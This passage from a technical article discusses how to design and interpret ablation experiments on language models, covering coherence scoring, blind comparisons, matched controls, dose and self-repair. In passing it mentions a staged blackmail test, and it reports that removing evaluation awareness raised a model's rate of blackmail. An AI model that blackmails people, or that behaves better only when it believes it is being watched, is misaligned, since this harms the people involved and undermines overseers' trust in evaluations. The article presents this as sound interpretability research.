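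Other papers from the same year report a closer match. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) makes that claim in its title. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares the picture-naming errors of stroke survivors with those of a deliberately damaged model that handles both images and text. The error patterns were the same, and some lesions reproduced the complete profile of an individual patient. Formal paraphasias, in which a person says a word that sounds like the right one, were a partial exception, since they were much rarer in the model than in the patients who made them most.

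The results don't directly contradict each other. Naming a picture takes a single word, which can go wrong in a limited number of ways, whereas a paragraph can show many symptoms at once. A search over many lesions is also more likely to find a match for a patient when the profile has only a few categories. Roll and colleagues argue that matching a lesion to the nearest type of aphasia can hide large differences in the underlying symptoms. Reducing a transcript to one label, such as "mechanical" or "experiential", carries the same risk.

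### Scoring coherence separately

If a study scored only experiential language, an ablation that reduced the model's output to a row of commas would look like a perfect success, because the commas contain no experiential language. More generally, the more an intervention damages a model, the better it can appear to remove whatever the researchers are counting.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by rating three things separately. A model grader gives each output 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the intended concept, for whether it follows the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

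H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

where c, i and f are the three ratings, and H is 0 if any of them is 0. An output that expresses the concept and relates to the instruction but is unreadable gets 2, 2 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.5.

An ablation study can use the same scheme, with the first rating measuring how completely the target property has disappeared. It should report all three ratings as well as the combined score. A combined score of 0 could come from fluent text that kept the property or from incoherent text that lost it, and those failures lead to different conclusions about the ablation.

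Even when text stays coherent, a change in its length can distort its score. If each sentence independently has a 5 percent chance of containing an expression of feeling, then 40 percent of ten-sentence answers will contain at least one, compared with 64 percent of twenty-sentence answers. An ablation that only shortened answers from twenty sentences to ten would therefore lower the measured rate by 24 points. Counting per sentence avoids this problem. A model grader may also give higher scores to longer or more polished answers. This is harder to correct, but comparing answers of similar length shows whether an effect depends on length.

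### Letting a program propose the differences

Reading hundreds of transcripts is slow, and a language model can do some of it. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) states the task precisely. Given two sets of texts, D(0) and D(1), the program looks for a sentence s, such as "is military-related", that is true of texts in D(1) more often than of texts in D(0). One can measure its success by

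gap(s) = share of D(1) where s is true − share of D(0) where s is true.

With baseline transcripts as D(0) and ablated ones as D(1), the result is a description of the change that comes with a number.

The program has to test its descriptions on texts it didn't use to find them. For example, it might read 20 transcripts from each condition and propose 50 unrelated descriptions, each true of half the texts that either condition produces. By chance alone, the best of the 50 will show a gap of about 35 percentage points on average, but its average gap on new transcripts will be zero. A human reader who looks through 40 transcripts and reports the most striking contrast has the same problem, though nobody knows how many descriptions the reader considered and dropped.

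*VibeCheck* (2024) describes a system for comparing language models that includes this kind of test. A model reads samples of the two models' outputs and proposes "vibes", or qualities on which the outputs might differ. By default, it reads 20 samples in each of three rounds, five at a time. A regression then selects the ten vibes that best predict which model wrote a text. On held-out prompts, the researchers measure whether judges agree about each vibe, whether the vibes still identify the model, and whether they predict which answer people prefer. They also compared the vibes with differences that human annotators had found. The first two tests can be used unchanged for an ablation, with the two conditions in place of the two models.

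The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction can be large. If two judges each call 90 percent of texts "formal", they will agree on 82 percent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Reporting only the 84 percent would make an almost useless judgment look reliable.

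A description can pass all these tests and still misidentify what a feature detects. The feature that Gurnee and colleagues suppressed in the blackmail test responded most strongly to scientific prose about bismuth, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so "technical writing" would be a natural description. But it also responded to April Fools' papers and to the staged blackmail scenario, which fits the words "fake" and "fraud" that the J-lens associates with it. The researchers concluded that it detects fabricated content. More passages of the same kind would have confirmed "technical writing" just as well, so choosing between the two descriptions required texts that fit only one of them.

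### A blind comparison, step by step

Readers who know which transcript came from the ablated model may find the change they expect. In a comparison that guards against this, the researchers would:

1. Fix the prompts, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing which transcripts people will read.
2. Draw pairs at random, with both transcripts answering the same prompt, and replace the condition labels with codes. Some pairs should contain two baseline transcripts and others a baseline and a control.
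3. Ask readers to describe the difference in each pair and guess which transcript is the ablated one. Reveal the conditions only when they have finished.
4. Turn the descriptions that recur into yes-or-no questions, and put these to a grader on fresh transcripts from other prompts. The grader sees one transcript at a time, without its condition.
5. Rate coherence separately.
6. Have people answer the same questions for a random subset of transcripts from each condition, and compare their answers with the grader's.
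7. Publish all the transcripts, with their conditions, scores and grading prompts.

The pairs of baseline transcripts show how often readers describe a difference when nothing was ablated. If readers call one of two baseline answers "colder" as often as they call an ablated answer "colder", the word is weak evidence about the ablation. The guesses test whether readers can see any difference at all. A reader who can't tell the conditions apart will get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2 percent of the time.

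Blinding fails when the ablation leaves obvious traces, such as repeated words, because readers soon learn to recognise them. Readers may then attribute other qualities to any transcript that looks damaged. Controls that cause a similar amount of damage make the ablation harder to identify, because a damaged transcript could also come from a control.

The human check in step 6 has to cover each condition separately, because a grader that works well on normal text may not work on ablated text. Let r be the true share of transcripts with some property, a the chance that the grader recognises it when it is present, and b the chance that the grader reports it when it is absent. The measured rate is

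m = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 in both conditions, true rates of 60 and 20 percent become measured rates of 58 and 26 percent. The grader's errors shrink the difference from 40 points to 32 but preserve its direction. If the true rate is instead 20 percent in both conditions, but odd phrasing in the ablated text raises b to 0.4 there, the measured rates are 26 percent for the baseline and 50 percent for the ablated model. The grader's errors cause the entire 24-point difference. Having people score a few dozen ablated transcripts would probably expose an error this large.

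## What a difference in text shows about the ablated part

Once a blind comparison has shown that ablated transcripts differ from ordinary ones, researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the part they ablated. The argument goes like this:

1. The text changed by more than chance can explain.
2. The ablation removed the content it was meant to remove, and little else.
3. An equally large disturbance elsewhere in the model doesn't change the text in the same way.
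4. Therefore, the model was using that content for this behaviour.

Statistics on the transcripts can show only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluation-awareness ablation, for example, clearly raised the rate of blackmail on its six prompts, but no control was reported, so the increase may not be specific to the part ablated.

### What the J-space ablation removed

An ablation that removes one kind of content should harm the tasks that depend on it and leave other tasks intact, so researchers need to test both kinds of task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first tests used two-step questions whose intermediate answer the model doesn't write, like the one about the animal that spins webs. The intact model answered nearly all of them correctly, and heavy ablation of the J-space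 brought its accuracy close to zero. If accuracy had stayed high, it would have meant that the ablation had probably failed to remove the intermediate answers.

On a large body of ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less at most positions. Where it did make a difference, the next word tended to depend on something the model had to infer from the whole passage, such as the historical setting of a speech or whether an article on an imaging technique was about diagnosis or physics.

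Gurnee and colleagues then ran the ablated model on fourteen tasks, and used the smaller Haiku 4.5, without ablation, as a reference:

| Effect of J-space ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score stays at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
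| Score falls well below that of Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions without options, multi-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
| Score holds up much better when the model writes out its steps | School mathematics |

General damage from the ablation could lower some of these scores without lowering others. The five tasks in the top row require the model to choose between options or copy a phrase from a text, and slight damage to the probabilities often leaves the same option most likely. A sonnet or a summary consists of many tokens, so the damage has more chances to change the text.

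The mathematics problems are better evidence of a specific loss. A solution with written steps is far longer than a bare answer, so damage that built up from token to token should have affected it more. Instead, the ablation affected bare answers more, which fits the idea that written steps can substitute for the J-space. But writing more also gives the model more chances to correct a mistake, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

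An ablation can also remove less than its name suggests. To get a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The part of the vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. Suppressing "spider" in the J-space therefore probably leaves most of the model's representation of spiders intact.

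To compare the two parts, the researchers had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item with another by swapping either the J-space part of the two concept vectors or the remainder, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. This smaller effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space values at their original level, so the remainder seems to affect the answer only by changing the J-space in later layers. The result supports the claim that the model names the sport using the form of the concept in the J-space, though it holds much more information about that sport elsewhere.

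### Disturbances of equal size

The simplest control is to remove a random direction instead of the chosen one, but this usually changes the activations much less. If the residual stream h has d dimensions, it typically extends about

length of h / √d

along a random direction. With a length of 64 and 4,096 dimensions, that is 64/64 = 1. If h extends 8 along the direction for "spider", removing a random direction disturbs the model only an eighth as much. A control of matched size therefore subtracts a vector of length 8 in a random direction r:

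h′ = h − 8r.

Even this control may be too weak, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the workspace layers, an MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors by up to about ten times as much as random directions. A random change that starts out the same size as the real one is then much smaller after the next layer. If the text stays the same under the control, the researcher can conclude that not every change of that size has the effect, but every change to a strongly amplified direction might still have it. Researchers can deal with this by matching the control's effect on the output to the ablation's, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, or by using control directions that have a clear role of their own.

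One such control removes the direction for an unrelated word. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted J-lenses to three open models and ablated the direction for a concept each prompt was about. The models kept 72, 71 and 61 percent of the answers they had got right before. When they ablated an unrelated word's direction instead, all three models kept every answer. But an unrelated word's direction is probably barely active at that point, so removing it may have changed the activations very little.

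For attention heads, the usual control is to ablate an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The layers should match because an earlier head has more components after it, so ablating it can affect more of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues used this control when they studied "broadcast heads", which carry J-space content from one token position to another. They identified these heads from the weights alone. If W is the product of a head's value and output matrices, the head turns a direction v at one position into Wv at another. In a broadcast head, Wv is larger when v is a J-lens vector than when v is a random direction, and Wv is more similar to v than to other J-lens vectors. The researchers ablated the 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers that scored highest on both measures together, by setting their outputs to zero at every position.

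| Measure | Broadcast heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports an injected concept (0.54 without ablation) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |
| Fall in experiential language, relative to the fall under full J-space ablation | About a third | Almost none |

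Ablating the broadcast heads changed the most likely token more than twice as often as the other ablation did, so the two weren't equally disruptive. But an ablation that leaves 95 percent of those tokens the same is unlikely to reduce reports from 0.54 to 0.09 through general damage. The researchers also chose the heads by their weights, not by how much removing them lowered the reports. The evidence about experiential language is weaker, because most of its fall under full J-space ablation presumably doesn't depend on these heads.

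### The same intervention on different tasks

A researcher can compare one intervention across several tasks, instead of two interventions on one task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
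| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, but the swap had little effect on how it continued the passage or detected the inserted sentence. General damage can't easily explain this, because the model still wrote good Spanish and its wrong answers would have been correct for French. The J-lens listed the passage's language about equally often in all the tasks, so finding content in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it there for the task.

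The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage itself when continuing it. In a second experiment, on the length of lines in eleven passages, the swap covered every position. For one passage, the model normally said that a line had 46 characters, but it said 65 after a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. But when the model continued the passage, it broke its lines in the same place with and without the swap. In that case, the J-lens found no numbers in the J-space even before the swap, so the swap had little to act on.

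Wang and Reid's version of the language test measured how often the J-lens listed the language when a task depended on it and when it didn't. The rates differed by 100 percentage points in Qwen3.6-27B, and by 38 and 25 points in two smaller models. So, at least in these models, the content an ablation could remove can depend on the task as well as the text.

### How much to remove

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating the six strongest induction heads raised a measure of local repetition in the model's text by 0.31, while ablating randomly chosen other heads lowered it by 0.02. Restoring the original activations reversed almost all of the increase.

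Ablating induction heads makes the model's text loop, and this result passes the test with random heads. But induction heads are known to help the model repeat earlier text, so their function is unlikely to be preventing repetition. Without them, the model may fall back on cruder ways of predicting the next word, which produce loops. An ablation shows how the rest of the model behaves without a part, but preventing that behaviour may not be the part's normal function.

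Repetition peaked with three to five heads ablated and fell as more were removed, perhaps because the text became too random to contain repeated phrases. With enough heads ablated, a badly damaged model could therefore get the same repetition score as a healthy one. Testing several ablation strengths guards against mistaking one for the other. An effect that grows steadily while the text stays coherent is more convincing than one large effect at a single strength.

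The dose can also vary without the researcher intending it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements as true or false. For each true statement they made a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, then recorded the activity of a neuron that separates the two. Let a be its activity on the statement in the prompt, a′ its activity on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

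λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value for the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron's activity is 10 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, so that m = 7. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 14 / (4 − 10) = −2.3, well past the value for "false". On the false statement, the dose is 14 / (10 − 4) = +2.3, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Zero ablation would therefore push both answers towards "false" instead of removing the information. Replacing the activity with its mean over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs, especially when a and a′ are close together.

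### When the text stays the same

An ablation can leave the text unchanged even when the ablated part contributes to the behaviour, because another component may make up for the loss. In the example with A and B, removing A lowered the output from 8 to 0. If we add a component C that gives max(0, 2 − A), the output is still 8 while A is 2, because C gives 0. When A is removed, C gives 2, so the output is 2 instead of 0. Without B, the output would be 2 both before and after removing A, and A would seem to have no effect.

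McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found behaviour like this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge to measure each layer's direct effect on the score of the most likely next token and the total effect of ablating that layer. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and can also disrupt later layers, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

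When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the most likely token's score more than it normally does. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

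C is a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and becomes active only when A is removed. A component that always gives −A is a counterweight that already opposes A in the intact model, and its contribution becomes zero when A is removed. Both contributions rise by 2 when A falls from 2 to 0, so the rise from a single ablation can't distinguish them.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair comes from counterweights. They varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carried more than half of each model's true/false judgment, and measured the contributions of later components. Of the 81 later components they measured across four models, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. A line fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range. If a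 component were a backup that switched on only after a large loss, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also behaved as counterweights.

The argument is convincing for the components they measured, but in the four larger models they chose components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also measured only one answer token on one kind of judgment, and they leave open whether the result applies to generated text. Other models may have both kinds of response. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more, while other heads almost stopped suppressing copied words. Removing the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs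 of selected later heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so an edge ablation can miss repair that a global ablation triggers.

Ablating several components together can reveal a backup. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the indirect-object task. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the effect of ablating each alone, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were ablated raised this to 94 percent.

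### When a narrow ablation isn't enough

A model can also rebuild the ablated content itself. Wang and Reid tested this in Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that passes the residual stream through the same 48 layers four times before it predicts a token. When they removed one concept's direction during the second pass only, the model kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they instead removed the ten directions that together best reconstructed the residual stream in that pass, it kept only 6. Removing ten directions for random tokens left 87 to 97 percent of answers intact across the three models tested. The concept's direction had seemed irrelevant in the second pass because later passes could restore it.

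Their swaps show this recovery more directly. When a swap during the second pass failed to change the answer, the new answer had typically reached seventh place among the possible tokens by the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth pass, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. Swapping during every remaining pass changed the answer in 38 percent of trials, compared with 21 percent for the second pass alone.

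Most language models, including Qwen3.6-27B, don't reuse their layers like this. The wider ablation made less difference in Qwen3.6-27B, which kept 64 percent of answers with ten directions removed and 72 percent with one. Still, a later layer in an ordinary transformer can write a removed concept back into the residual stream, so if ablating one direction over a few layers has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

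### Every combination, including the worst

Even a broad ablation tests only one combination of parts. In this invented example, the rest of the model contributes 5, and parts P and Q either cancel each other or act as main part and backup:

| | Intact | Without P | Without Q | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P gives 3, Q gives −3 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| P gives 3, Q gives 3 only if P is missing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

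A researcher who removes two parts together would conclude that they do nothing if their effects cancel out, and one who removes them separately would conclude the same if one part is a backup for the other.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue that parts of a model are unimportant on a given input only if researchers can remove them in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Their method splits the model's weights into simple pieces. For each piece at each token, it estimates an importance g between 0 and 1, then multiplies the piece by a number anywhere from g to 1, so a piece with g = 1 has to stay whole and one with g = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.

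Thirty pieces that can each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations, too many to test. Besides trying random combinations, the method uses gradient ascent to search for values of m that maximize the KL divergence from the original output. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance so that even these adversarially chosen ablations change the output only slightly. Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

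Researchers could use the same kind of search on heads or directions before reporting that a group of them plays no part in a behaviour. A failure under the worst combination would be harder to interpret, because the search may find activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the harm could then come from spoofing instead of lost information.

### Whether intervening changes the mechanism

All this assumes that the model works much the same way during the experiment as it normally does. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) question this in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. The model writes out partial sums, such as "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed a number in one step, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the next sum became 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the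 change only 39.3 percent of the time, which suggests that it often doesn't rely on what it has written.

They then focused on one step and controlled where the model's attention went. For the "undisturbed" condition, they took attention patterns from runs on 20 other problems with no changed numbers and imposed them on the changed problems. For the "disturbed" condition, the 20 other problems also contained a changed number.

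| Attention pattern | Model follows the changed number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Imposed from undisturbed runs | 73.3% |
| Imposed from disturbed runs | 14.7% |

The model still followed the changed number at a low rate when the researchers imposed attention patterns from disturbed runs, so imposing a pattern from other problems isn't enough on its own to make the model follow that number. Kang and colleagues conclude that changing a number makes the model shift its attention away from it. A researcher who only replaced the number would therefore underestimate how much the model depends on the written sum in an ordinary run. When the model continued freely after a change, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of 60 answers that the researchers labelled by hand.

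A change in the output may not mean that the model normally relies on the part that was changed. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a representation that the model doesn't normally rely on activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. According to Ahmad and colleagues, other researchers dispute that interpretation.

One reply is that an ablation, unlike a wrong number, leaves the text consistent. The number 611 contradicts the line before it, so a model has good reason to discount it. The objection is probably strongest for ablations prone to spoofing, such as resampling, and weaker for optimal ablation.

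Researchers can also measure how much of an ablation's effect comes from redirected attention, as Kang and colleagues did. On a fixed text, they can record the attention pattern from the baseline run, impose it on the ablated run, and compare the result with an ablated run where attention can adjust. Kang and colleagues borrowed patterns from other problems, which worked only because they had put all the written solutions into the same format. Taking the pattern from the same text avoids this requirement. But holding attention fixed is another intervention, and the outputs of MLP blocks can still change in response to the ablation.

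Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest a third reply. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, and already did so before the intervention, then the experiment reveals a fixed property of the model instead of creating a new mechanism. But Kang and colleagues report that even a small error can move the model onto another route. The two studies used different tasks and interventions, so both may be right. Repeating an ablation at several small doses would help show which description fits a particular case, because a proportional response would produce a gradual change and a switch to another route would produce a jump.
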